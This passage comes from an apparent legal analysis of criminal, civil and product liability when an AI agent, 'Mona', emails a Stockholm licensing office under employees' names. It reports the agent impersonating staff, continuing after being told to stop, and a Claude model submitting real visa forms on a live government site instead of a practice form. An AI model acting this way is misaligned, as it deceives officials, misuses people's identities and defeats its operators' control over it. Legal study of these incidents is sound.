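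The same court made an exception in *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), where it let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work on the building had cost it business. The contractor was working on the restaurant's premises, so the harm was easy to foresee and fell on a particular business. A rival bar has no such connection with an email between the café and the city. The beer wholesaler has a better chance with its claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Mona would have written to it directly. In Sweden, the bar and the wholesaler would normally both have to show that a crime had caused their loss.

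The two employees face a similar obstacle. A week spent correcting the record may cost them money, but it is not bodily injury or property damage, and courts restrict negligence claims for distress alone. Their claims over the use of their names are more promising.

The licensing office is in an even weaker position because it has probably lost only time. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a US appeals court refused to make a railway pay for the city's emergency response to a derailment, including an evacuation. It held that the public normally bears the cost of public services, even when someone's negligence has made them necessary, unless a statute provides otherwise. Under the same rule, Stockholm would be unlikely to recover the much smaller cost of answering two emails. Swedish municipalities can charge fees for handling alcohol licence applications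 and supervising licence holders, and Stockholm could more realistically cover its officials' time through those fees than by suing the café.

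## False statements to a regulator and loss of the approval

The licensing office could not recover the cost of answering Mona's emails, but it could report a false statement to the police or refuse the café a licence. A conviction usually requires a person with a guilty mind, such as a London man who sent emails under other people's names. No one at Andon Labs is known to have met that requirement.

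### The Heaven nightclub emails

The police asked Westminster City Council for an urgent review of the licence of Heaven, a well-known LGBT nightclub in London. The council then received many emails, apparently from neighbours, complaining about the club. Philip Kolvin, a barrister who represented Heaven, writes that the emails were variants of each other and that AI had plainly composed them. A petition with over 2,000 signatures included 144 Ryans and 128 Zoes but no foreign names.

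The council declined to investigate and admitted all the material as evidence. Heaven's owner had to defend the licence and also show that the residents were invented. According to *Heaven nightclub*, a note from Kolvin's chambers (11KBW), the councillors who heard the case disregarded the messages. The club could have closed if the councillors had accepted them.

Two of the emails came from Aldo d'Aponte, a local businessman. On 16 April 2026 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement in connection with the review. This was the first known conviction for this offence under the Licensing Act 2003. Kolvin explains that the emails were false because they claimed to come from residents who either did not exist or were not d'Aponte. Hello Rayo's *Iconic LGBT+ nightclub left in limbo amid AI-generated complaints* reports that he received a 12-month conditional discharge, which means no punishment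 unless he offends again in that time. He also had to pay £85 in costs and a £26 surcharge.

The case resembles Mona's because the conviction rested on a lie about who was writing. AI had little to do with the legal result. Mixmag's *Westminster resident pleads guilty to falsifying statements in attempt to shutter Heaven* notes that prosecutors did not mention AI in court. D'Aponte would have been just as guilty if he had typed every word himself. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to consider what happens when a program chooses the false name.

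### The visa applications

In a later American case, as in Stockholm, no human is known to have wanted to deceive an official. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. The model submitted one in May 2026 and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

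Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) confirms that the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, but does not name the agency. The best explanation so far comes from a small news site, where Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the model's task was to complete a practice form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the live site and submitted incomplete applications.

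A White House task force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, and according to Cross, the staff wanted the model to fill in a harmless exercise. It is also unclear whose details the model entered. Invented test data would mislead the department about whether an applicant existed, while using a real person's details would be impersonation.

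In Stockholm, someone knew about Mona's first email before Mona sent the second. The August applications differ because Anthropic's staff apparently did not know about the May application when the model submitted them. According to the task force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September.

### The main offences

The US, British and Swedish offences below all cover lies to officials, but they require different states of mind:

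| Offence | What the defendant must do | Mens rea | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US false statements, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | Make a false statement, use a false document or conceal a fact | Knowing and willful | The falsehood is material and concerns a federal matter |
| False statement in licensing, Licensing Act 2003, section 158 (England and Wales) | Make a false statement in connection with a licensing application, review or notice | Knowledge or recklessness | None about the statement's importance |
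| Unlawful use of identity, Swedish Criminal Code, chapter 4, section 6b | Pose as someone by using their identity details without permission | Intent | The impersonated person suffers harm or inconvenience |
| False certification, Swedish Criminal Code, chapter 15, section 11 | Give false information in a document about who one is, or about something other than one's own affairs | Intent | The document could mislead as evidence |

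The federal offence under § 1001 carries up to five years in prison. The defendant must act "willfully", which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The visa applications went to a federal department, so § 1001 could cover them if a human had the necessary state of mind. It would not normally cover an email to a city office in San Francisco. California makes it an offence to impersonate a real person online, but the impersonator must act knowingly and aim to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, so wanting a quicker reply may not be enough.

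A human who deliberately wrote to a federal agency in a colleague's name could also face a charge of aggravated identity theft under 18 U.S.C. § 1028A. The statute adds a mandatory two years in prison when someone knowingly uses another person's identity without lawful authority during certain felonies, including a § 1001 offence. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited this charge to cases where the misuse of identity is at the crux of the crime. That condition is easy to meet if the signature is the only lie in the letter.

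Section 158 is the easiest of the four offences to apply to a false sender. It carries a fine but no prison sentence. A person can commit it by signing, supplying or using a document that contains a false statement, and recklessness is enough. A British café owner could therefore be guilty if they knew that an agent might sign a false name and unreasonably let it write to the council anyway, even if they did not want it to use one.

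Unlawful use of identity is the Swedish offence closest to Mona's conduct. Mona posed as employees, using their names, apparently without permission. An employee who had to spend an afternoon convincing the office that they had not sent the email would probably have suffered inconvenience. But Swedish crimes require intent unless the provision says otherwise, and no human is known to have intended the impersonation.

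False certification fits less well because, under the Criminal Code, an electronic document generally counts only if the reader can reliably check who issued it. A typed name at the end of an ordinary email probably fails that test, but an application signed with BankID should pass.

Sweden also has an offence of careless declaration, which applies when someone, through gross negligence, gives false information in a written statement made on their honour or under a similar assurance. If a permit form required such a statement, and an employee signed it without reading what Mona had filled in, the employee could be guilty. This is one of the few ways carelessness alone could lead to a conviction, and it requires a human to sign.

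### When letting an agent continue becomes a crime

American criminal codes often follow the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a guide for legislatures. As Gervais and Nay explain, it ranks guilty states of mind, from most to least serious, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In Mona's case, evidence of someone's state of mind would include staff messages about the first email, any changes to the agent's access and the time that passed before the second email.

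For the first email, the worst plausible finding is negligence, because no published evidence shows that anyone at Andon Labs expected Mona to sign a colleague's name. Negligence is not enough for any of the four offences in the table.

The second email is harder to assess. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that people are reckless if they know of a risk and unreasonably take it. Someone who sincerely believed that the order to stop would work was not reckless in this sense, even if the belief was careless. Andon Labs had found that its agents often ignored instructions. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the person supervising Mona knew of the risk, and a company report that this person might not have read would not prove that.

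A third email would remove most of this defence, because anyone who left Mona with an unchecked mailbox after the second would have known that telling it to stop did not work. That would be a strong case of recklessness under section 158.

In Sweden, the same facts might even amount to intent. The lowest form of intent there covers someone who realizes that a result may follow and is indifferent to whether it does. Telling Mona to stop is evidence against indifference, but reading a second false email and doing nothing because the office was replying quickly would be evidence of it.

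Recklessness is generally not enough under § 1001, but a prosecutor can sometimes prove knowledge through willful blindness. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, this means that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An operator would meet that test if it stopped keeping copies of its agent's letters after the first impersonation so that nobody would find another, but not if it was merely too busy to read them.

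An operator that intends a false statement does not avoid liability by having an AI agent make it. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had. A manager who instructs an agent to pose as a colleague when writing to a federal agency has the criminal intent and is using the agent to carry out the act. The same should be true if the manager avoids the word "impersonate" but tells the agent to use whichever names get the fastest replies, knowing that it will pose as colleagues.

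An operator may also know how often an agent lies without knowing which messages are false. Suppose an agent signs a false name on one email in ten, at random, and its operator, knowing this, lets it send 50. The chance that at least one has a false name is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. Under the Model Penal Code, people cause a result knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it, so a prosecutor could argue that the operator knowingly caused a false statement.

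A good objection to this argument is that courts do not treat a company that builds skyscrapers as knowingly causing each accident, even though over decades it can be practically certain that some worker will be hurt. The objection is weaker for false signatures, because construction is useful and can never be entirely safe, whereas an operator can check the names on 50 emails. Even so, a court would probably be more willing to find that the operator was reckless than that it knew a particular email was false.

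AI companies' own reports may become evidence on this question. In an assessment of earlier security incidents, Anthropic described Claude as showing "recklessness", by which it meant a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The term describes the model's behaviour and is not an admission that any employee was legally reckless. But Anthropic also said it had described milder forms of the behaviour before, so it could hardly deny knowing about the general risk. Under § 1001, a prosecutor would still have to connect that knowledge to the visa forms and prove more than awareness of a risk.

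### How companies become guilty

In the United States, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a hotel company's antitrust conviction even though its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions.

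If a human manager at a federal contractor posed as a colleague to speed up a permit, the company could be guilty even if a director had forbidden it. If an AI agent did the same, it would not have committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company, so the prosecutor would need to find a human who had.

Courts have sometimes found that a company had guilty knowledge by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together employees' knowledge when deciding whether a bank had willfully failed to report large cash withdrawals. Prosecutors could try this argument with Mona's second email if one person knew about the first impersonation and another knew that the agent often ignored orders.

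Every piece of knowledge in the bank's case belonged to a human, so that case does not support adding whatever Mona "knew" to the company's knowledge. Other courts have doubted that innocent employees' separate knowledge can add up to an intention to deceive. Combining what people at Andon Labs knew might show that the company understood the risk of another false email, but it would not show that anyone wanted one.

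English courts have traditionally attributed a crime to a company only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind committed it. Small companies are easier to convict under this rule because the founder may also be the person who reads the agent's emails. Since 2023, a company has also been guilty of certain economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The licensing offence is not one of those crimes, although a government bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending the senior manager rule to all crimes.

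Under section 187 of the Licensing Act, if a company commits an offence with an officer's consent or because of an officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too. A director who ignored warnings about an agent could be convicted under this section, but only if the company was itself guilty.

In Sweden only humans can commit crimes, but a prosecutor can ask a court to impose a corporate fine for a crime committed in the course of business. The fine ordinarily ranges from 5,000 kronor to 10 million kronor. The company is liable if it failed to do what could reasonably be required to prevent the crime, or if the offender held a leading position or had special responsibility for supervision.

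Andon Labs might well fail the prevention test, since it apparently had no check on whose name Mona signed. But the fine also requires a crime, and the two most relevant offences require intent. Poor supervision is therefore not enough if no human intended the impersonation or was indifferent to it.

### Failure to prevent fraud

A newer British offence targets companies that benefit from fraud without their leaders' knowledge. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025, a large organization is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. The organization has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

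The offence applies only to large organizations, so it would not cover a company as small as Andon Labs. An organization counts as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. A national chain of cafés could easily qualify.

Associated persons include employees, subsidiaries, legal agents and anyone else who performs services for the organization. Software like Mona is very unlikely to be an associated person, even though it performed services for the café in the everyday sense, because the Act refers to a "person", which in British statutes normally means a human or an organization.

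Even if a court stretched the word "associate" to include an AI agent, it would have to find that the agent had committed fraud. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss. The court would need one of the theories of machine intent to find that a program could be dishonest. An operator could also argue that a faster reply from the regulator is not money or property, although a prosecutor could answer that the purpose of a licence is to make sales.

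The offence is more useful when a human has acted dishonestly. If an employee of the chain told an agent to pose as a neighbour who supported the chain's application, the employee could be the associated person and the agent the means. A consultancy that used agents to file permit applications for the chain might also be an associated person, if someone at the consultancy acted dishonestly. To avoid liability, the chain would then have to show that its procedures were reasonable. If every human involved was honest, the chain would not be liable for this offence, however poor its procedures.

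### The faked public comments

American authorities have already penalized companies for impersonating very large numbers of people to a regulator. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treated traffic. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE, reports that around 18 million were later found to be fake and that millions came from a single college student.

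Others came from lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that several of them submitted comments in people's names without their consent. Three firms agreed to pay over $4.4 million in 2021, and another three $615,000 in 2023. The broadband companies that funded a campaign of such comments paid no penalty, because James's office did not find that they knew about the fraud.

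These cases support holding a company responsible for putting real people's names on messages to a regulator, even if each message does little harm. They are limited as precedent because the firms settled and no court ruled on the arguments. People at the lead generators had also fabricated consent, whereas nobody at Andon Labs is known to have chosen the false names. The treatment of the broadband companies suggests that a business may escape liability if it pays a contractor for a result without knowing how the contractor achieves it. An operator could not claim ignorance so easily, because it runs its own agent and has the agent's records.

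New York's civil law may matter more to future operators than the amounts the firms paid. Section 63(12) of its Executive Law lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud in business. Courts have held that conduct that tends to deceive can be fraudulent under this section even if nobody intended to deceive. Conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person. If Mona had written to a New York licensing office, two emails in two employees' names might have been enough. The operator could argue that the section is meant for serious commercial fraud, but it could not rely on the lack of human intent alone.

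Proof can still be difficult. In 2025 an air quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 comments against a proposed rule to encourage heat pumps. Its staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments in their names. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four people who also denied sending emails. CiviClick ran the campaign with what it calls AI-powered advocacy tools. It denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

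Those denials are good evidence that something went wrong with some of the comments, but seven people are too few to show how many of the 20,000 were false. The café case would be much simpler, since an investigator would need to question only two employees and check one company's mailbox.

### Refusal and revocation without a guilty mind

A licensing office can refuse a licence without proving a crime. Under Sweden's Alcohol Act, applicants must show that they are suitable to run the business, given their personal and financial circumstances and any other relevant facts. Stockholm could therefore treat Mona's emails as evidence of poor control without deciding what anyone at Andon Labs intended.

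The regulator could reasonably argue that an operator whose software signs false names after being told to stop may also have trouble enforcing other rules, such as an alcohol licence holder's duty to stop staff from serving minors and drunk customers. The operator could answer that humans would serve the drinks, and that a fault in its correspondence is weak evidence of how the bar would be run. That answer would be more convincing if the operator had reported the emails itself and revoked Mona's access to the mailbox.

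Once a bar has a licence, the municipality can respond to a breach with a reminder, a warning or, in serious cases, revocation. These measures protect the public and are not criminal punishments, but losing a licence can cost a bar far more than a fine. Swedish authorities must also act proportionately, so a false name on a request for an update, promptly corrected, would hardly justify closing a bar.

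A more specific rule, section 37 of the Administrative Procedure Act, lets an authority change a decision to the holder's disadvantage if the decision is wrong because the holder supplied incorrect or misleading information. The section does not mention intent, so an honest operator could lose an approval because of what its software wrote. But the false information must have caused the error, so a false signature is not enough if the authority would have been right to grant the approval anyway.

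Under a partly similar rule in California, section 24200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state can suspend or revoke an alcohol licence if the applicant misrepresented a material fact in obtaining it. In England, a council reviewing a licence considers four objectives, including the prevention of crime and disorder. A false email would have to be relevant to one of them, which is easier to show if the sender has been convicted under section 158.

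### When a lie about the sender is material

American courts treat a statement as material if it naturally tends to influence, or could influence, the decision it was made for. The lie does not have to succeed, so the State Department's failure to process the visa applications would not by itself make their contents immaterial. But even a lie about identity can be immaterial. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court did not accept that a man's false date and place of birth were material to his application for citizenship, because the government had not shown that the true ones would have mattered.

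The Court examined causation further in *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), which involved a woman who had lied on her way to becoming a citizen. To convict her of obtaining citizenship illegally, the government had to show that the lie played a role in her getting it. The government could do so by proving that the truth would have disqualified her, or that it would have led to an investigation that would predictably have uncovered a disqualifying fact.

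These cases concern citizenship, but their reasoning is also useful for judging a false signature in a bar licence case. Suppose Mona asked in an employee's name when the office would decide. The true author's identity would not have changed whether the café qualified for a licence. The agent's apparent reason for using the name suggests that it expected to influence how quickly officials replied. That might be enough under a broad reading of § 1001, but it would be a poor reason to revoke a licence that the café deserved.

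The sender matters much more when the office relies on a particular person. If an email in an employee's name promised that she would supervise the bar, the office might have granted the licence because it trusted her, though she had promised nothing. A form that requires the manager's own declaration is an even clearer case. In the Heaven review, the complaints mattered because they seemed to come from people who lived near the club and could describe its effects. Once the neighbours turned out to be invented, the councillors had little left to consider.

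A false signature can also hide a fact about the premises. An official who learned that software was handling the application might have asked which human was in charge. If that was an employee who lived nearby but rarely came in, the office might have found that no one was ready to supervise the serving of alcohol. The false name would then have hidden a good reason to refuse the licence. If the operator had already appointed a qualified manager, the official would have found no such problem, and the false name would be a much weaker ground for revoking the licence.

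## When the developer of the model is liable

If Stockholm refused the café a licence because of Mona's emails, Google would lose nothing because it was not the applicant. Google supplied Gemini, the model behind the emails, so a claimant would have to sue Google over how it built, tested or sold the model. A claimant has a practical reason to do so because the café was nearly out of money by June and Google could pay almost any judgment.

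### Negligence in building and testing a model

A manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people it has never dealt with. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable to a driver whose wheel had collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. But someone who lost only money through Mona's emails faces the same obstacle in suing Google as in suing Andon Labs. An exception is less likely for Google because, unlike Andon Labs, it had no contact with the claimant.

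To show that Google was careless, the claimant would have to compare the cost of a safer model with the harm the model causes across all its users. Suppose that extra training to prevent false signatures costs $1 million, that the model sends 100 million business emails a year, and that each false signature does $500 of harm on average. If one email in 100,000 has a false signature, the harm is $500,000, and Learned Hand's formula does not require the training. If the rate is one in 10,000, the harm is $5 million, and skipping the training is careless.

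Google's own tests would be the best source for that rate. A claimant would ask whether Google had tried the model in simulated office work, how often it wrote under a human's name, whether it continued after being told to stop, and what Google changed before release. Nothing published about the café includes this information. In an American lawsuit the claimant could demand the records, but usually only after the claim had survived a motion to dismiss. If the tests had found frequent impersonation and Google had sold the model for use in agents anyway, that would be strong evidence of negligence. If Google had never tested for impersonation, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have. AISI's test in July came too late to show what Google should have known in the spring.

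Google would also blame Andon Labs for giving Mona a mailbox that nobody checked. A customer's carelessness does not excuse the developer if it was foreseeable, and some customers will obviously supervise their agents badly. But by the time of the second email, Andon Labs knew that Mona had impersonated someone, and no one has reported that Andon Labs told Google. Google's defence is therefore stronger for the second email than for the first, unless the claimant can show that Google knew its model often disregarded orders.

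### Whether a model is a product

Product liability can be stricter than negligence. A company that sells a cracked bottle must pay for the customer's cut hand even if its inspections were excellent. But the American rules were developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply them to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although it suggested that software might be one if it fails to work as designed.

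Google could argue that Mona's emails were only words, and a claimant could reply that the harm came from a program that sent a message under the wrong name. More recent litigation gives the claimant some support. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed, including a claim that Google had supplied a component. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general filed a suit on 1 June that includes both negligence and strict liability claims. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University. Both cases involve far graver harm than the false signature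 caused in Stockholm, and neither has produced a final ruling that a language model is a product.

Gemini was one component of Mona, which also included Andon Labs' instructions, tools and email access. A component supplier is generally liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier helped substantially to build it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Google had no reported part in building Mona, so the claimant would have to show that Gemini was defective. Baker McKenzie expects the rules on defects, component parts and warnings to play a significant role in California, where Google could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

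### A safer design for a model that signs letters

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, as a cracked bottle does. A design defect is present in every unit. Every copy of a given Gemini version is the same, so a tendency to sign colleagues' names looks like a design defect. The claimant must then usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

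Stopping the model from ever writing in a human's name would not be a reasonable alternative, because people constantly ask models to draft letters for them to sign. A better design would let the model write in a person's name if that person will read and send the draft. If the model sends the email itself, it could sign as the company's AI agent unless its instructions said that the named person had agreed. This design seems feasible, since an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues refused to forge a sender's address, although the request to do so was explicit.

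Google would answer that a model cannot check whether an employee has agreed, and may lack information about whether an email tool sends a message at once or saves it as a draft. The operator knows both, and can easily fix the signature in its own email system. A court could reasonably conclude that the missing safeguard was Andon Labs' mistake and not a flaw in Gemini. The claimant's best reply is that Mona reportedly used the names because officials would answer a human faster. Google could train a model not to influence people by adopting a false identity, and that training would not depend on any facts about the café's staff.

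This argument is easier to make in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Google would then have to explain why it had not used the safer design.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would instead classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under the usual rule for such defects, the claimant would not have to propose a better design, and Google's care would be no defence. The claimant would still have to show that the data was inadequate, for example because it contained many letters that assistants had written in their employers' names and few examples of when this is wrong. Text from ordinary offices plausibly fits that description, but no one has shown that Gemini's training data does. The classification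 is also awkward because a manufacturing defect is normally a departure from the product's design, such as a crack in a bottle, and a model that accurately learns the patterns in its data has not departed from its design. Herbosch concedes that the distinction between the two kinds of defect does not fit AI neatly.

He argues more broadly that AI agents need limited changes to tort law rather than a new system. He compares proving what caused an AI system's harm to proving causation in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. A claimant in Mona's case would have a similar problem, since a better-trained model might also have signed the wrong name.

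### Warnings to the operator

A developer that knows of a non-obvious danger may also have to warn its customers. It could usefully tell them that the model sometimes sends messages under real people's names and may continue after being told to stop, and that a human should check its outgoing mail. A café owner who had never used an AI agent might well act on such a warning.

The argument is weak in Mona's case, because courts generally do not require warnings about dangers the user already knows, and Andon Labs had published its own report on deceptive agents. The claimant would also have to show that a warning would have changed what happened, but Mona still had access to email after the first email had given Andon Labs a clearer warning than any Google could have written.

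### Contracts between developer and operator

Developers usually sell access to their models on standard terms, which commonly shift much of the cost of an accident to the operator. Andon Labs' contract with Google is not public.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars impersonating a person without disclosure in order to deceive. A developer can cut off an operator that breaks such usage terms, or claim damages from the operator. No one at Andon Labs is known to have chosen to impersonate anyone, but Google could rely on the instrument view and argue that Andon Labs, as the operator, did so through its software. The policy could also count against Google, because Google would find it hard to call impersonation unforeseeable after banning it. Google could reply that it foresaw people misusing the model, but not the model choosing a false name by itself.

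Disclaimers and liability caps limit what the operator can recover from the developer. If the café lost a licence because of Gemini's behaviour, Andon Labs might have accepted the model "as is", or Google might owe it no more than a year's fees.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for claims by others, and it protects a developer only to the extent that the operator can pay. Suppose a court orders Google to pay the beer wholesaler 20,000 kronor and Andon Labs has promised to indemnify Google. The wholesaler never agreed to the indemnity, so it can collect the full amount from Google, which then has to recover it from Andon Labs. If Andon Labs has only 18,486 kronor, the amount the café had left in June, Google bears the remaining 1,514 kronor as well as its legal costs.

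### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, even if customers use it only through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Information is not a product under the directive, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. Google might use that exclusion to argue that a false email is only content, much as the publisher did in the mushroom case. But the directive states that software can cause damage "through its execution", which better describes an agent that composes and sends an email.

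Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Swedish Government sent its draft Product Liability Act, *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026), for legal review on 13 August, and the act would take effect on the same date as the directive's deadline.

Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant need only prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Google could not avoid liability just by listing impersonation among the model's known risks. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Google therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had programmed Mona to sign an employee's name.

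The Swedish draft has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A developer would find it hard to use this defence for a future model with Mona's habit, because Andon Labs has already published its account of the emails.

The draft also helps claimants when only the developer holds the evidence. If Google disobeyed a court order to produce its test records, the court would presume that the product was defective. The court would presume the same if the claimant showed that a defect was probable but fully proving it was impossible or particularly difficult. Google could rebut the presumption in either case.

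Andon Labs might count as a manufacturer. The draft covers anyone who develops a product, including a product first used in the developer's own business. Andon Labs built Mona and ran it in the café, so Mona would be its product and Gemini a component. As the component's maker, Google could escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from Mona's design or from Andon Labs' instructions, and its best evidence would be the unchecked mailbox.

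The Swedish Government explains that contract terms cannot reduce a victim's rights under the Act, but that businesses may agree on how to divide the final cost among themselves. If a claimant succeeded against both companies, an indemnity from Andon Labs would therefore still be valid between the two. If the manufacturer is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the importer or the manufacturer's representative can also be liable, so a claimant in Stockholm might not have to sue a company in California.

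None of this applies to Mona's emails. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Under the Swedish draft, the Product Liability Act of 1992 continues to govern earlier products, but it covers software only as a necessary part of a physical product, such as a computer's operating system. Gemini was stand-alone software that Andon Labs was already using in the spring.

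Which law applies depends on when the product reached the market, not when the harm occurred. If a café went on using an unchanged model from 2026 and the model hurt someone in 2028, the old law would apply. The new law would cover a model that a developer first sold in January 2027. The answer is less clear when a developer heavily updates an older model, because the parties could dispute whether the update created a new product.

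### What the office and the employees could recover

The licensing office could recover nothing under the directive even if Google had first sold Gemini after the deadline, because the directive compensates only natural persons (human beings). The same rule excludes the beer wholesaler and a rival bar if they are companies.

The impersonated employees are natural persons, but the directive does not cover most of the losses they could have suffered. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy do not by themselves give rise to liability. An employee could not recover for time spent convincing an official that someone else had written the email, or for the misuse of their name.

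An employee might recover compensation for psychological injury. The directive covers harm to mental health if it is medically recognized and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Ordinary embarrassment or annoyance would not qualify. Suppose the model signed an employee's name on a licence application, officials accused the employee of lying in it, and a doctor then diagnosed a depressive illness. The employee could claim for the illness and any income lost because of it. They would still have to prove that the false signature caused the illness, and that the model's tendency to sign people's names made it unsafe and not merely unreliable.

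American product liability law similarly limits recovery for purely financial losses. The employees would do better with claims over the use of their names or, in Sweden, claims under the General Data Protection Regulation, which the directive does not affect.

The EU rules could matter much more after an accident. If an agent faked a fire inspection report and a customer was injured as a result, the customer could sue the developer without having to prove that the developer was careless.

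### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed a second directive, for claims that depend on proof of fault. In February 2025 it announced a plan to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under specific conditions. If a claimant had shown that Google carelessly failed to test Gemini for impersonation, a court might have presumed that this failure led to the false signature, without the claimant having to explain how the training had produced it. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence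 Liability Directive* lists businesses as well as consumers among those who would have gained new rights, so the proposal, unlike the Product Liability Directive, might have helped the beer wholesaler.

The proposal would have added little to a claim over Mona's actual emails. Its power to order evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, and a café's correspondence would probably not have involved one. National law would still have determined which losses a claimant could recover, so in Sweden the wholesaler would normally have had to show that a crime caused its loss.

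### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, as in Stockholm, the agent's developer and its user are different parties. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The dispute over disguised browsing centred on Perplexity's decision not to include a signal in the browser's identifying text that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

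Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against unauthorized computer access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the preliminary injunction that Judge Maxine Chesney granted on 9 March 2026. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit stayed the injunction, then vacated it on 4 August and sent the case back to her. The March decision is therefore no longer good support for the idea that an operator's freedom to contact someone might not extend to its AI agent.

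In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the laws concern access by a person, and that Perplexity's Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The user gained access to Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but on the evidence so far this did not mean Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems.

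Google could similarly argue that its model generated Mona's words, but Andon Labs wrote to the licensing office, because it had set Mona to work and connected it to email. This is the instrument view, which now has some support from a federal appeals court. It helps a claim against the operator and weakens any claim that treats the developer as the sender.

The decision does not protect Google from negligence or product liability claims, which depend on how Google made the model rather than on who sent the email. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. He also interpreted the access laws narrowly because they are primarily criminal, a reason for caution that would not apply to an ordinary claim for damages. The comparison is imperfect too, because Comet's users had asked the Assistant to shop, whereas no one is known to have asked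 Mona to impersonate anyone.

The court did not decide whether it is wrongful to hide that an AI agent is acting. If Chesney eventually rules on that, the ruling may be of little use against Google, because Perplexity decided how its agent would identify itself to Amazon, while Google did not choose the name on Mona's emails. Amazon had also objected before the browser's release, whereas no one has reported that Stockholm's licensing office had told anyone to keep AI agents away.

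### California v. OpenAI

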